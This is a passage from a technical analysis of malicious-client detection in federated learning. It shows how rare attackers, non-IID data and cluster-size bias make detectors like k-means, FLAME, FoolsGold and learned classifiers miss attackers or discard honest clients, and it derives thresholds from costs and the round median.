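At a distance of 6, the detector catches nearly every attacker regardless of the training ratio, because few clients of either class score near the threshold. At a distance of 1, it flags almost nobody. It misses more than half of attackers when the distance is below $\sqrt{2\ln((1-p)/p)}$, which is 2.1 when 10% of clients are malicious, 3.0 at 1% and 3.7 at 0.1%.

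These distances are larger than one might expect from good published results. The detector by Quan and colleagues had an area under the ROC curve between 0.96 and 1.00. If the scores are normal with equal spread, an area of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of about 2.5. At 1% malicious, the threshold with the fewest errors would then miss 73% of attackers. An area of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 3.3 and a miss rate of 40%. The area summarises performance over all thresholds, so it does not show whether training has put the threshold in a bad place.

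Lyu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for support vector machines with many features. Let $r$ be the number of features divided by the number of rare training examples, and let $s$ again be half the distance between the centres. As the number of features grows, their theorem distinguishes the following cases:

| Separation relative to scarcity | Without correction | With the boundary in the right place |
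|---|---|---|
| $s^2$ much larger than $r$ | Both error rates approach zero | No correction needed |
| $r$ between $s^2$ and $s^4$, far from both | The miss rate approaches 100% | Both error rates approach zero |
| $r$ much larger than $s^4$ | No better than guessing | Still no better than guessing |

In the middle case, a detector that seems useless may have a good score but a badly placed boundary. In the last case, adjusting the boundary does not help, and the server needs better features or more malicious examples. The theorem compares rates of growth in an idealised limit, so an operator cannot tell which case a real detector falls into by plugging in its numbers.

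### How non-IID clients create overlap

Non-IID data make honest clients' updates vary more, which widens the spread of benign scores. Both *BoBa* (2024), a method for detecting backdoors, and *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning* describe this variation as an obstacle to detection. If two classes are four standard deviations apart and non-IID data double the spread of both, they are then only two of the new standard deviations apart. By the threshold formula, the miss rate would rise from 2.3% to 16% with balanced training, and from 20% to 90% with 1% malicious examples.

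If only the benign scores spread out, the rule with the fewest errors may even flag nobody. Suppose benign scores have a standard deviation of 2, while malicious ones keep a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 4. The score that most strongly suggests a client is malicious is then about 5.3, which is 29 times as probable for a malicious client as for a benign one. But when 1% of clients are malicious, benign clients outnumber them 99 to 1, so even a client with that score is more likely to be benign.

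This assumes that the training examples reflect the wider spread. A server that makes benign examples from its own small data set may miss much of the variety among real clients. Its detector would then keep the old threshold of 3.15, although benign scores would be more spread out in deployment than in training. The false-alarm rate would rise from 0.08% to 5.8%, or 57 of 990 honest clients. So non-IID data can make a trained detector err in either direction, depending on whether the training set included clients with unusual data.

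Tests of a real federated detector give some support to the link between non-IID data and weaker detection. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) studies federations that adapt CLIP, a frozen image-and-text model, by training only a short learned prompt. Clients send the server embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their images, and a small neural network checks these for traces of a backdoor trigger. On aircraft pictures, the defence cut the backdoor's success rate from 86.7% to 0.1% with the most even data split tested, but the backdoor still succeeded 84% and 90% of the time with the two most uneven splits. On food pictures, success under the defence rose from 3% with the most even split to 37% with the most uneven. On pet pictures, it never exceeded 10%.

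These figures measure the backdoor's success, not the share of malicious clients the detector missed, so they do not establish that overlapping scores were the cause. They also vary erratically between neighbouring settings. The defence ranks clients by how many of their images it flags, and uneven splits may give some attackers too few images to rank highly.

### Which federated detectors are exposed

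This shift can occur only in detectors that learn from labelled examples of both classes, benign and malicious. These include the network by Quan and colleagues, which learns from labelled updates, and Sibai, which learns from labelled models. Detectors such as GShield are not affected because they model only benign updates. Nor is k-means, although it has a different weakness when there are few attackers.

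SABRE-FL learns from labelled embeddings, so a shortage of poisoned examples can bias how it classifies single images. Khan, Chandio and Anwar report that its network labels more than 90% of embeddings correctly on data sets it was not trained on, but they do not give the ratio of clean to poisoned training examples. The server then removes a fixed number of clients, starting with those that have the most flagged images. This ranking offers some protection, because the attackers may still have the most flagged images even when the detector flags too few. However, the server removes the same number of clients in a round without any attackers.

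*FIDELIS* (2025) combines federated learning with a blockchain and uses a "judge model" to classify updates. It reports that the judge detected malicious updates with about 95% to 100% accuracy after six or more passes of training, in federations of 50, 100 and 150 clients where 25% of clients were malicious. A separate test included malicious shares as low as 5%, but it measured the accuracy of the shared model, which stayed above 98% with up to 35% malicious clients. When only 5% of clients are malicious, the shared model can remain accurate even if the judge misses them, so this test does not show how well the judge detects attackers when they are rare.

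Both the training ratio and the miss rate are reported for two of the detectors examined. Sibai was trained on a set with 42% malicious models and missed at most one attacker in nine in a test with mildly non-IID data. The other detector, Waffle, is presented in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients* (Licciardi, Leo and Carbone, 2026). Before federated training starts, Waffle uses compressed summaries of the clients' data, not their updates, to detect clients whose images are blurred or noisy, whether through sabotage or a faulty sensor. The server trains it on simulated clients, half benign and half malicious, and generates a new set for every pass.

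With 40% of the real clients malicious, the better version of Waffle missed 7% of them on CIFAR-10 but 42% on pictures of clothing. Its precision on the clothing pictures implies a false-alarm rate of only about 1.5%. A boundary too close to the malicious clients produces this pattern, yet malicious examples were not scarce in training. A more likely explanation is that the simulated clients did not resemble the real ones closely enough. A high miss rate alone therefore does not prove that imbalance is the cause, and giving the malicious examples more weight would not correct a mismatch between simulated and real clients.

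Licciardi and colleagues also tested Waffle with 90% malicious clients, but neither they nor Götz and colleagues report what happens when the malicious share of the training set changes. The results for the detectors examined therefore include no direct measurement of the boundary shift on client updates.

An operator can check for this shift by retraining the detector in two ways and testing each version on the same fresh clients. The first is to add benign examples while keeping the malicious ones fixed, which changes the ratio between the classes. If the detector then misses more malicious clients but the area under the ROC curve holds steady, the score still separates the classes as well as before and the boundary has moved. The second is to add examples of both classes at a fixed ratio, which gives the detector more information about attacks. If the area under the curve then improves,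 the detector was short of malicious examples, and a new threshold would have recovered only part of the loss.

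## How clustering detectors fail when the malicious group is small

K-means tends to flag benign clients as malicious because its boundary cuts through the benign group, whereas a detector trained on few malicious examples tends to miss attackers. A server that relies on k-means may discard dozens of benign clients to remove two attackers, and in some rounds it discards the benign clients and keeps the attackers.

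### Splitting a round into two groups

K-means treats each client as a point whose coordinates are the features of its update. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts with two centres, often at random positions. It assigns every client to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its clients, and repeats until no client changes group.

The two groups come without labels, so the server needs a rule for deciding which one is malicious. It usually discards the smaller group, assuming that attackers are a minority. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) names DPFLA and FLGuardian among the defences that work this way. The rule works if k-means has separated the attackers from the benign clients. With 2 attackers among 100 clients, that would mean one group of 98 and one of 2, but k-means is inherently biased against such an uneven split.

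### Why k-means prefers groups of similar size

K-means looks for the split with the smallest within-group variation $W$, which is the sum of squared distances from each client to the centre of its group. Let the groups have $N_1$ and $N_2$ clients and centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and let $\mu$ be the average of all $N$ clients. The total variation $T$ around $\mu$ is the same for every split, and it has three parts:

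$$T = W + N_1\lVert\mu_1-\mu\rVert^2 + N_2\lVert\mu_2-\mu\rVert^2$$

Write $D$ for the distance between the two centres. Because $\mu$ is their weighted average, it lies at a distance of $\tfrac{N_2}{N}D$ from $\mu_1$ and $\tfrac{N_1}{N}D$ from $\mu_2$. Substituting these distances gives

$$T = W + \frac{N_1N_2}{N}D^2$$

Since $T$ and $N$ are fixed, the split with the smallest $W$ is the one with the largest $N_1N_2D^2$. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (He, 2024) uses this form to explain the uniform effect. For 100 clients, $N_1N_2$ is 2,500 for a 50–50 split, 2,100 for a 70–30 split and 196 for a 98–2 split. To match the 50–50 split's $N_1N_2D^2$, the 98–2 split needs centres about 3.6 times as far apart.

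Suppose each client has a single feature. Benign values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and the attackers all have the same value, $a$ standard deviations above the benign average. Separating the 98 benign clients from the 2 attackers gives $N_1N_2D^2 = 196\,a^2s^2$. If k-means instead cuts the benign clients in half, the averages of the two halves lie $0.80s$ on either side of the benign average. The attackers join the upper half and pull its average toward them, so the distance between the centres is

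$$D = 0.80s + \frac{49 \times 0.80s + 2as}{51} \approx (1.56 + 0.039a)\,s$$

The correct split wins only if $196a^2$ exceeds $49 \times 51 \times (1.56+0.039a)^2$, which requires $a$ to be at least 6.5. With 30 attackers and 70 benign clients, the same calculation gives 2.5. For any malicious fraction $p$ in the round, the required distance is

$$a = \frac{0.80}{\sqrt{p(1+p)} - p}$$

When attackers are rare, this is roughly $0.8/\sqrt{p}$, so a malicious fraction a quarter as large requires about twice the distance.

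Few detectors have features that separate attackers from benign clients by 6.5 standard deviations. In the previous section, an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 corresponded to a distance of 3.3 standard deviations. At that distance, a threshold at $2.3s$ would flag about 1% of benign clients and miss 16% of attackers. K-means would instead split the benign clients between clusters, even though the score separates attackers well.

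The halfway cut is a convenient comparison, but k-means can do slightly better by moving the cut toward the attackers. Against the best such cut, 2 attackers must be about $6.7s$ away to be separated. If they are $6s$ away, the best boundary lies $0.37s$ above the benign average, and the attackers' group includes about 35 benign clients. With 30 attackers at a distance of $2.5s$, the best boundary puts all 30 in one group, but that group also includes about 12 of the 70 benign clients.

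Lloyd's algorithm can also settle on a split worse than the best one. With 2 attackers $8s$ away, the correct split is clearly better, but the algorithm can stop at a boundary $0.7s$ above the benign average, which puts about 24 honest clients in the attackers' group. Running it from several starting positions and keeping the result with the smallest $W$ reduces this risk.

These numbers come from clustering theory and an idealised distribution, not from measurements on client updates. Real updates have many features, which usually makes the problem worse because k-means splits the clients where they vary most. For example, if the benign clients have a standard deviation of $2s$ on a second feature, perhaps because some hold different data, and the attackers are average on that feature, k-means will split the clients on the second feature unless the attackers are at least about $11s$ from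 the benign clients on the first.

### What the server discards

If k-means splits the clients by a feature unrelated to the attack, the attackers fall into either group by chance. Suppose it divides 98 benign clients into groups of 52 and 46. If both attackers fall into the group of 46, the server discards that group and catches them, but 46 of the 48 clients it flags are honest. If they fall into the group of 52, the server discards the 46 honest clients and keeps both attackers, so its miss rate is 100% and its false-alarm rate is 47%.

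With a single feature, the attackers' effect on the boundary tends to make their group the smaller one. The server is then more likely to catch them, but it also wrongly flags a large share of the honest clients.

K-means with two groups always returns two groups, even when a round has no attackers. Cutting a normal distribution in half removes 64% of its variation, so a large fall in $W$ does not show that a second group exists. The server therefore also discards nearly half of the honest updates in such a round, with no benefit. This happens often when attackers are rare, because most small rounds then contain none.

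The measured loss of accuracy can still be small. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested DPFLA with no malicious clients, its accuracy was 98.6% on handwritten digits, compared with 99.4% for plain averaging, and 81.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.0%. The 20 clients held similar data, so the model could probably learn from the remaining clients most of what it would have learned from the discarded ones. But average accuracy does not show whether the server keeps discarding the same kind of client. If k-means separates clients by their data, the smaller group may be the same minority in every round, and the model will learn little from it.

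Filtering can do much more harm when client data is non-IID. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) compared eight ways of combining updates, one of which uses clustering. On non-IID data, some of them failed even with no malicious clients. Most of the eight do not cluster, so these failures point to a general risk in filtering diverse clients and do not measure the uniform effect.

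### Choosing better features and a better rule

*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) presents LFighter, a defence against attackers who relabel one class as another, such as dogs as cats. LFighter keeps two-group k-means but changes both the features and the rule for choosing the malicious group. Honest clients train the model to recognise dogs as dogs, while attackers train it to call them cats, so their updates conflict in the part of the last layer that belongs to those two classes. LFighter finds the two classes with the largest last-layer gradients and clusters only the gradients for those classes.

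Jebreel and colleagues had one client train a model with about 11 million parameters, first honestly and then with flipped labels. The angle between the two full updates was only 0.41 degrees, compared with 69 degrees in the last layer and 115 degrees in the gradients for the two classes involved. These larger angles counter the uniform effect, because k-means separates a small group correctly only if it is far enough from the rest. However, the features are suited to label flipping, and they would not separate an attack that leaves its traces elsewhere in the model.

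LFighter then scores each group. For every client, it finds the largest angle between that client's gradient and any other in the group. It averages these angles to measure the group's angular spread, and multiplies the spread by the group's share of all clients:

$$\text{score}_g = \frac{N_g}{N}\times\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i\in g}\max_{j\in g}\theta_{ij}$$

The server discards the group with the lower score, since attackers with a common aim tend to send similar updates. Suppose 60 attackers have a spread of 30 degrees and 40 honest clients have a spread of 80. The scores are 18 and 32, so the server correctly discards the attackers even though they are the majority. If k-means puts a single client in its own group, that group has a spread of zero and the server discards it.

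This score improves the choice between the two groups but does not change which clients are in each group. If k-means produces mostly honest groups of 54 and 46, each with a spread of 80 degrees, the scores are 43 and 37, and the server discards the group of 46. Because the procedure always discards one group, it can remove almost half of the honest clients even in a round without attackers.

Jebreel and colleagues tested LFighter with 0% to 50% attackers, in steps of ten percentage points. They report that on CIFAR-10 with IID data, LFighter kept the honest clients' contributions and excluded all attackers, even at 50%. The smallest nonzero share they tested on CIFAR-10 was 10%, or 2 of 20 clients. That is a much easier case for k-means than 2 of 100, because by the formula above, the attackers must be $3.4s$ away with 20 clients and $6.5s$ away with 100.

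### Testing whether there are two groups

A server can avoid splitting an honest round by first checking that the two clusters are far enough apart. According to *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018), Auror removes a small cluster only if its distance exceeds a threshold. In the one-feature example, the halves of an honest round have centres $1.6s$ apart, so a threshold of $3s$ would leave it intact. The server would still catch 2 attackers $7s$ away if k-means found the best split. If they were $6s$ away, k-means would produce centres only $1.9s$ apart, and the server would keep every client, including the attackers.

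The server discards few honest clients as long as they form one group. If they form two distant groups, for example because two kinds of hospital take part, the server may discard the smaller one in every round. The server also needs a reliable estimate of $s$, which the attackers' updates can inflate.

FLDetector uses a more general test, the gap statistic, which Robert Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2001. It compares the variation left after forming $k$ groups with the amount that would remain if the data had no groups at all:

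$$\text{Gap}(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log W_k^{\text{ref}}\right] - \log W_k$$

The reference data, marked "ref", are random points spread evenly over the same range. If one group fits about as well as two by this measure, FLDetector detects no attack and flags no clients. Otherwise, it splits the clients' anomaly scores into two groups with k-means.

Cutting evenly spread points in half reduces their variation to a quarter. Two groups therefore have the larger gap only if k-means reduces the variation in the real scores by more than a factor of four. For a normal distribution, the factor is 2.75, so the test correctly finds one group in an honest round. For a share $p$ of attackers at a distance of $as$, the correct split reduces the variation by a factor of $1+pa^2$. This exceeds four only if

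$$a > \sqrt{3/p}$$

The table compares this distance with the one at which k-means itself prefers the correct split to cutting the benign clients in half.

| Malicious share of the round | Distance for k-means to prefer the correct split | Distance for the gap statistic to find two groups |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 26s | 55s |
| 1% | 8.8s | 17s |
| 2% | 6.5s | 12s |
| 5% | 4.5s | 7.7s |
| 10% | 3.4s | 5.5s |

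The gap statistic prevents false alarms in honest rounds, but at these fractions the attackers must be about 1.6 to 2.1 times as far away before the server acts. Two attackers among 100 clients at a distance of $10s$ would be obvious on a plot, and k-means would isolate them, but the gap statistic would find only one group. These distances assume normal scores and large samples, and allowing for sampling error raises them slightly. An operator who is mainly worried about a few backdoor clients may therefore do better with a distance threshold.

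Even when a detector separates malicious from benign clients correctly, it fails if the server picks the wrong group as malicious. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested FLDetector on non-IID data with 20 malicious clients among 100. When backdoor attackers trained on data with a trigger and sent the resulting updates without scaling them, FLDetector flagged 3.8% of benign clients and missed 5% of attackers on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 54% of benign clients and missed 85% of attackers. When the attackers crafted their updates more carefully, it flagged all 80 benign clients and none of the 20 attackers on three image data sets.

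FLDetector labelled every client wrongly, so it must have separated the attackers from the honest clients perfectly and then reversed the labels. It treats the group with the higher anomaly scores as malicious, but the attackers' updates were apparently easier to predict than the honest clients', so they scored lower. Discarding the smaller group would have caught all 20 attackers. If the two rules disagree, a server could treat that as a warning and avoid permanently excluding any client based on that split.

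### Density clustering and its smallest group

Density clustering groups clients that lie close together, so it does not need the number of groups in advance. DBSCAN, a common method, links clients that lie within a set radius of one another and have enough neighbours, and it labels isolated clients as noise. HDBSCAN keeps the groups that persist across many radii. Its main setting is the minimum group size.

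This avoids the preference for equal groups but creates a different problem when there are few attackers. If the minimum group size is seven, six attackers cannot form a group, however similar they are. HDBSCAN either leaves them unclustered or puts them in a benign group, so the detector's performance depends heavily on how the server treats unclustered clients.

**FLAME** sets HDBSCAN's minimum group size at just over half of the clients in a round, so that only one group can form, and discards every client outside it as malicious. This means it can catch a single attacker. But in a round of 100 clients, a group of 51 is large enough, so the server can discard up to 49 honest clients.

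Jia and colleagues tested FLAME in a federation with no malicious clients. Compared with plain averaging, it lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.0% to 94.8% on handwritten digits. FLAME also limits the length of updates and adds noise, so discarding honest clients accounts for only part of this loss. When 20% of clients were malicious, FLAME cut one backdoor's success rate on pictures of clothing from 95% to 2% but left another's at 99%.

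**LFighter's variant for extreme non-IID data**, where each client holds examples of only one class, also discards unclustered clients. HDBSCAN, with a minimum group size of two, forms roughly one group per class. Attackers who relabel sevens as ones form a group near the honest clients who hold ones. When two groups have their largest gradients for the same class, the server discards the smaller group and every unclustered client. Jebreel and colleagues point out that this can catch even a single attacker.

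In their test with 100 clients, the variant flagged no honest clients. Ten clients held the attacked class and ten held the class the attackers used as a label, so honest clients had others to cluster with. The only hospital with data on a rare disease would have no similar client to cluster with, and the server would discard it as it would a lone attacker. The operator must also know which variant to use. Jebreel and colleagues suggest plotting the gradients, asking clients which classes they hold, or inferring the classes from the signs of the clients' last-layer gradients.

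**FLForensics**, which Jia and colleagues propose, looks for attackers after someone has found an input that triggers a backdoor. It uses stored updates to estimate how much each client pushed the model toward the wrong label on that input, and toward the same label on a random input. Attackers should score high on the trigger input and low on the random one. Honest clients with many examples of that label should score high on both.

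HDBSCAN then clusters these pairs of scores, with a minimum cluster size of seven. A test on pictures of fruit had only 40 clients, 8 of them malicious. If two attackers had fallen outside the main malicious cluster, the remaining six would have been too few to form one. Jia and colleagues therefore duplicated every client's scores, which gave 80 points and allowed four clients to form a cluster.

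With $c$ copies of each client, the smallest possible group has $7/c$ clients, rounded up. Duplication works much like lowering the minimum group size and has the same limit. A lone attacker would need seven copies to form a group, but then every honest client could also form one on its own. In the fruit test, the method made no errors against two attacks. Against a third, it flagged 1 of 32 honest clients and missed 1 of 8 attackers.

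FLForensics's rule for choosing malicious groups can flag honest clients when the attackers form no group. The rule considers each group whose average score on the trigger input is positive. It divides the group's total score on the random input by its total on the trigger input, and flags the group if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all such groups combined. The combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group always meets the condition. If all these groups are honest, the server will therefore flag at least one honest group.

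A test with a weak trigger shows the same pattern. FLForensics missed all 20 attackers and flagged 10 of 80 honest clients. The backdoor rarely worked, so the missed attackers did little harm, but excluding the ten honest clients would have been a mistake. FLForensics also compares each unclustered client with the combined ratio, which gives it some chance of catching a lone attacker.

### Using clients known to be benign

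EnCAgg, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues, starts from the benign clients instead of looking for a malicious group. The server must know at least two clients that are certainly benign. EnCAgg reduces all gradients to the two dimensions in which they vary most, then sets the clustering radius from the distances between the known benign clients. The default radius is the 20th percentile of those distances, which makes the clusters tight.

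The server then runs DBSCAN and selects the cluster containing the two honest clients whose distance set the radius. If neither is in a cluster, it selects the cluster nearest to them. It keeps the members of that cluster that are close enough to a known honest client. It also keeps the unclustered gradients for now, because some may come from honest clients with unusual data.

A small neural network next generates artificial gradients around the edge of the benign cluster. When the server runs DBSCAN again, these can connect honest outliers to the cluster. The server discards the artificial gradients and any others still outside the cluster, then averages the rest. This means it can remove a lone attacker, and it doesn't have to split a round into two groups when every client is honest.

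When 2 of 20 clients (10%) were malicious and sent updates close to benign ones, EnCAgg reached 81.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 39.5% for DPFLA. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested EnCAgg on a news recommender with 50 clients and a 5% malicious share, where the results nearly matched those without an attack. Avoiding a forced split helped mainly under attack, since EnCAgg's accuracy was less than 0.1 points above DPFLA's on both image data sets when no client was malicious.

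Zhang, Yang and colleagues measure how much accuracy EnCAgg loses, but not how many honest clients it flags. With no attack, EnCAgg was 0.8 points less accurate than plain averaging on handwritten digits and 0.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. Removing the network that generates artificial gradients lowered the news recommender's results by only about 0.1 points, so readmitting honest outliers seems to have mattered little for average performance, though it may matter more for those clients.

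The known honest clients must also represent the rest of the federation. If all of them are large city hospitals, the radius will reflect only the differences among city hospitals, and the server may reject an honest rural one. A consortium can probably vouch for a varied set of members more easily than the operator of an app with millions of anonymous users can.

### Changing k-means itself

Adding more clusters to k-means may not separate the attackers, because the extra centres may settle among the honest majority. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Hearing Lips in Noise*, used 40 clusters for speech sounds and found that most centres gathered in the common classes. They corrected this by removing points from large clusters and adding artificial ones to small clusters. If a server did the same with client updates, the artificial points could make one unusual honest client look like a real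 group.

He describes two other established remedies. One gives points in small groups more weight, which also increases the influence of outliers. The other forms many small groups of similar size and then merges neighbouring ones. Its running time grows with the square of the number of points. This is a serious drawback for large data sets, but probably not for a round of 5,000 clients, which has about 12.5 million pairs.

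He's own method, equilibrium k-means, makes the centres repel each other through the data. Ordinary k-means counts only the distance from a point to its nearest centre. Equilibrium k-means replaces this with a weighted average of the distances $d_k$ to all centres, where $d_k$ is half the squared distance to centre $k$:

$$h = \sum_k w_k d_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-\alpha d_k}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha d_i}}$$

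Nearer centres have larger weights $w_k$, and a larger $\alpha$ brings $h$ closer to the distance to the nearest centre. Differentiating $h$ shows how strongly a point attracts centre $k$:

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial d_k} = w_k\left[1-\alpha(d_k-h)\right]$$

This is positive for a nearby centre but negative if $d_k$ exceeds $h$ by more than $1/\alpha$. A point close to one centre therefore pushes the other centre away. A large benign group contains many such points, so it can push the second centre out toward a small group and prevent both centres from settling inside the benign group.

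He reports that the method was competitive with other methods on balanced data and clearly better on imbalanced data, across 4 synthetic and 16 real data sets. Combined with a neural network, it improved clustering accuracy by 35% on an imbalanced set of handwritten digits. None of these tests used client updates, so they do not show how the method would perform as a poisoning detector.

A server could not tell from the repulsion whether the small group is malicious. In the income experiment by Khandpur Singh and colleagues, 19 honest clients with records of black people took part alongside a single attacker. A method that finds small groups more reliably might isolate all 20, and the server would then discard 19 honest clients to remove one attacker. Equilibrium k-means with two centres can also still split a round that has no attackers. The second centre might settle on a few honest outliers,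 which would exclude fewer clients than cutting the round in half, but the same outliers could be excluded every time.

### When the attacker has no accomplices

FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues designed to defend against Sybil attacks, compares clients in pairs instead of grouping them. It adds up each client's past updates and measures the angles between the totals. If a client's total points in nearly the same direction as another's, the server gives that client's updates less weight. It rescales the weights so that at least one client keeps full influence.

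FoolsGold works better when there are more attackers. It stopped an attack by 990 fake clients alongside 10 honest ones, but did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. In one single-attacker test on network intrusion records, it reduced the influence of an honest client whose updates resembled the attacker's.

A lone attacker can still do substantial damage. In a demonstration with plain averaging, ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and attackers labelled 1s as 7s. One attacker made the model misread 36% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96%. This setup made the attack easier because only one honest client held any 1s.

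FoolsGold penalises honest clients most when their data are alike. Jebreel and colleagues found that on handwritten digits with IID data, it penalised honest clients for their similarity and let some attackers' updates through. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while most other defences stopped it when up to 40% of clients were attackers.

Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum to FoolsGold. Multi-Krum removes a set number of updates that lie far from their nearest neighbours. With that number set to one, Multi-Krum stopped a lone attacker and FoolsGold stopped five colluding attackers, but neither method could stop both attacks by itself. The combination removes one client every round, even when no attacker is present. In a round of 20 honest clients, that is a false-alarm rate of 5%, and with non-IID data the removed client is likely to be the one with the most unusual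 data.

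## Setting the threshold within one round and across rounds

A server that compares each client's score with a threshold can keep every client when a round has no attackers. If the detector outputs a probability, the operator can derive the threshold from the relative harm of keeping an attacker and removing an honest client. Anomaly scores have no fixed scale, so servers usually calculate the threshold from the current round's scores, which makes it depend on the number of attackers in that round.

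### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Suppose a detector gives a client the probability $P$ of being malicious. Flagging the client costs $(1-P)\,c_f$ on average, where $c_f$ is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it in costs $P\,c_m$, where $c_m$ is the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

$$P > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

With equal costs, the cutoff is 50%. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, it is 1%.

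The same rule gives a threshold for the single score used earlier, where benign scores follow $N(0,1)$, malicious scores follow $N(d,1)$ and a share $p$ of clients is malicious:

$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\left[\ln\frac{1-p}{p} - \ln\frac{c_m}{c_f}\right]$$

A high cost of misses therefore lowers the threshold in the same way that a shortage of attackers raises it. For $d = 2$ and 1,000 clients, 10 of them malicious, the rule gives these results:

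| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Probability cutoff | Score threshold | Miss rate | Attackers caught | Benign clients flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 3.30 | 90% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.15 | 56% | 4 | 16 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 1.60 | 34% | 7 | 55 |
| 99 | 1% | 1.00 | 16% | 8 | 157 |

An operator who moves the threshold back to 1.00, halfway between the two averages, just to undo the effect of imbalance treats one miss as being as bad as 99 false alarms. That may be reasonable for a backdoor in a malware detector, but it is hard to defend for reversed labels in a large federation, where missing every attacker may lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

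Wrongly banning a client does more harm than ignoring one update, so one detector can have two cutoffs. The server might ignore an update when the probability of poisoning exceeds 5% and ban the client only when it exceeds 95%.

### Correcting for a different malicious fraction

A detector's probabilities reflect the malicious fraction in its training set. If a share $p_{\text{train}}$ of the training examples was malicious and a share $p_{\text{use}}$ of the real clients is, the server can correct the log-odds by adding the difference between the two prior log-odds:

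$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{use}}}{1-P_{\text{use}}} = \ln\frac{P_{\text{train}}}{1-P_{\text{train}}} + \ln\frac{p_{\text{use}}}{1-p_{\text{use}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{1-p_{\text{train}}}$$

If a detector is trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign examples and used where 1% of clients are malicious, the correction divides the odds that a client is malicious by 99. An output of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. An output of 99% becomes 50%. Sibai's training set was 42% malicious, so if the detector's outputs were accurate probabilities on that mix, an output of 90% would become about 11% in a federation where 1% of clients are malicious.

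The right value for $p_{\text{use}}$ is normally the malicious fraction in the population, even if the server samples only 20 clients and the fraction in the round must be a multiple of 5%. Before the server looks at any scores, each randomly sampled client has the population's probability of being malicious. Misestimating this fraction by some factor shifts the threshold about as much as misestimating a cost by the same factor. At $d = 2$, a tenfold overestimate of either the malicious fraction or the cost of a miss lowers the threshold by about 1.15.

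This correction is standard probability theory, and it works only if nothing but the malicious fraction has changed. If real attackers or real benign clients look different from the training examples, as probably happened with Waffle's simulated clients, the corrected probability will still be wrong. The correction also relies on accurate probabilities, which are less likely when malicious examples are scarce, so the server should check its cutoff on labelled updates that it did not use for training. If training gave malicious examples extra weight, $p_{\text{train}}$ should be their weighted share, or the server will correct for the imbalance twice.

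### Using the round's average as the threshold

In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, the server trains a model on public data and uses the resulting updates to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error is larger for updates unlike those in the training set. In each round, the server calculates this error for every client's update and flags the clients whose error exceeds the mean.

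One advantage of this rule is that an attacker cannot know the threshold in advance, since it depends on all the updates in the round. But the rule works only when there are many attackers. Suppose benign errors follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and malicious errors are close to 3. If a share $p$ of the round is malicious, the mean error is $1 + 2p$, which is $10p$ benign standard deviations above the benign average. The false-alarm rate is therefore

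$$F = 1 - \Phi(10p)$$

With 30% malicious clients, the threshold is 1.6 and the server flags about 0.1% of benign clients. With 2% malicious clients, the threshold is 1.04 and the server flags 42% of benign clients, about 41 of 98, to remove two attackers. In a round without attackers, it flags half the clients.

The attackers in this example are ten standard deviations from the benign average, so nearly any threshold between 1.6 and 2.4 would separate the two groups. The false alarms come entirely from the rule that sets the threshold. The published experiments could not reveal this problem at low fractions of attackers, because 20 to 50 of the 100 clients in each round were attackers.

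### Adding a margin, or starting from the median

An obvious repair is to flag only clients that are more than two standard deviations above the mean. This works well when attackers are rare, but it fails when they are common, because they raise both the mean and the standard deviation. If all attackers have the same score, they can never be more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the mean, however extreme that score is. The limit is 7 with 2% attackers, 3 with 10% and 2 with 20%. Above 20%, the server therefore flags none of them. With a margin of three standard deviations, this happens above 10%.

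The median is less sensitive to attackers than the mean, so the server can use it instead. The server can also replace the standard deviation with the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation for a normal distribution. The table compares the rules for large rounds, assuming malicious errors have a mean of 3 and the same spread as benign ones.

| Malicious share of the round | Mean: benign flagged | Mean plus two deviations: benign flagged | Mean plus two deviations: attackers missed | Median plus two deviations: benign flagged |
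|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50% | 2.3% | – | 2.3% |
| 2% | 42% | 0.01% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 16% | under 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 2.3% | under 0.01% | 60% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 99% | under 0.01% |

The mean and median rules miss almost no attackers in any of these cases. Only the median rule works across the whole range. Using three deviations instead of two would lower its false-alarm rate in an honest round from 2.3% to 0.13%. Unlike SafeFL's median rule, it sets the threshold above the median, so it doesn't have to reject half the clients.

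These figures come from statistical theory and assume benign scores form a single bell curve. In the income experiment by Khandpur Singh and colleagues, the 19 honest clients with minority data might score very differently from the rest. The majority would then determine both the median and the spread, so the server could flag all 19. The less robust rule might keep them, because the standard deviation reflects both groups and would be larger.

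### Removing outliers repeatedly

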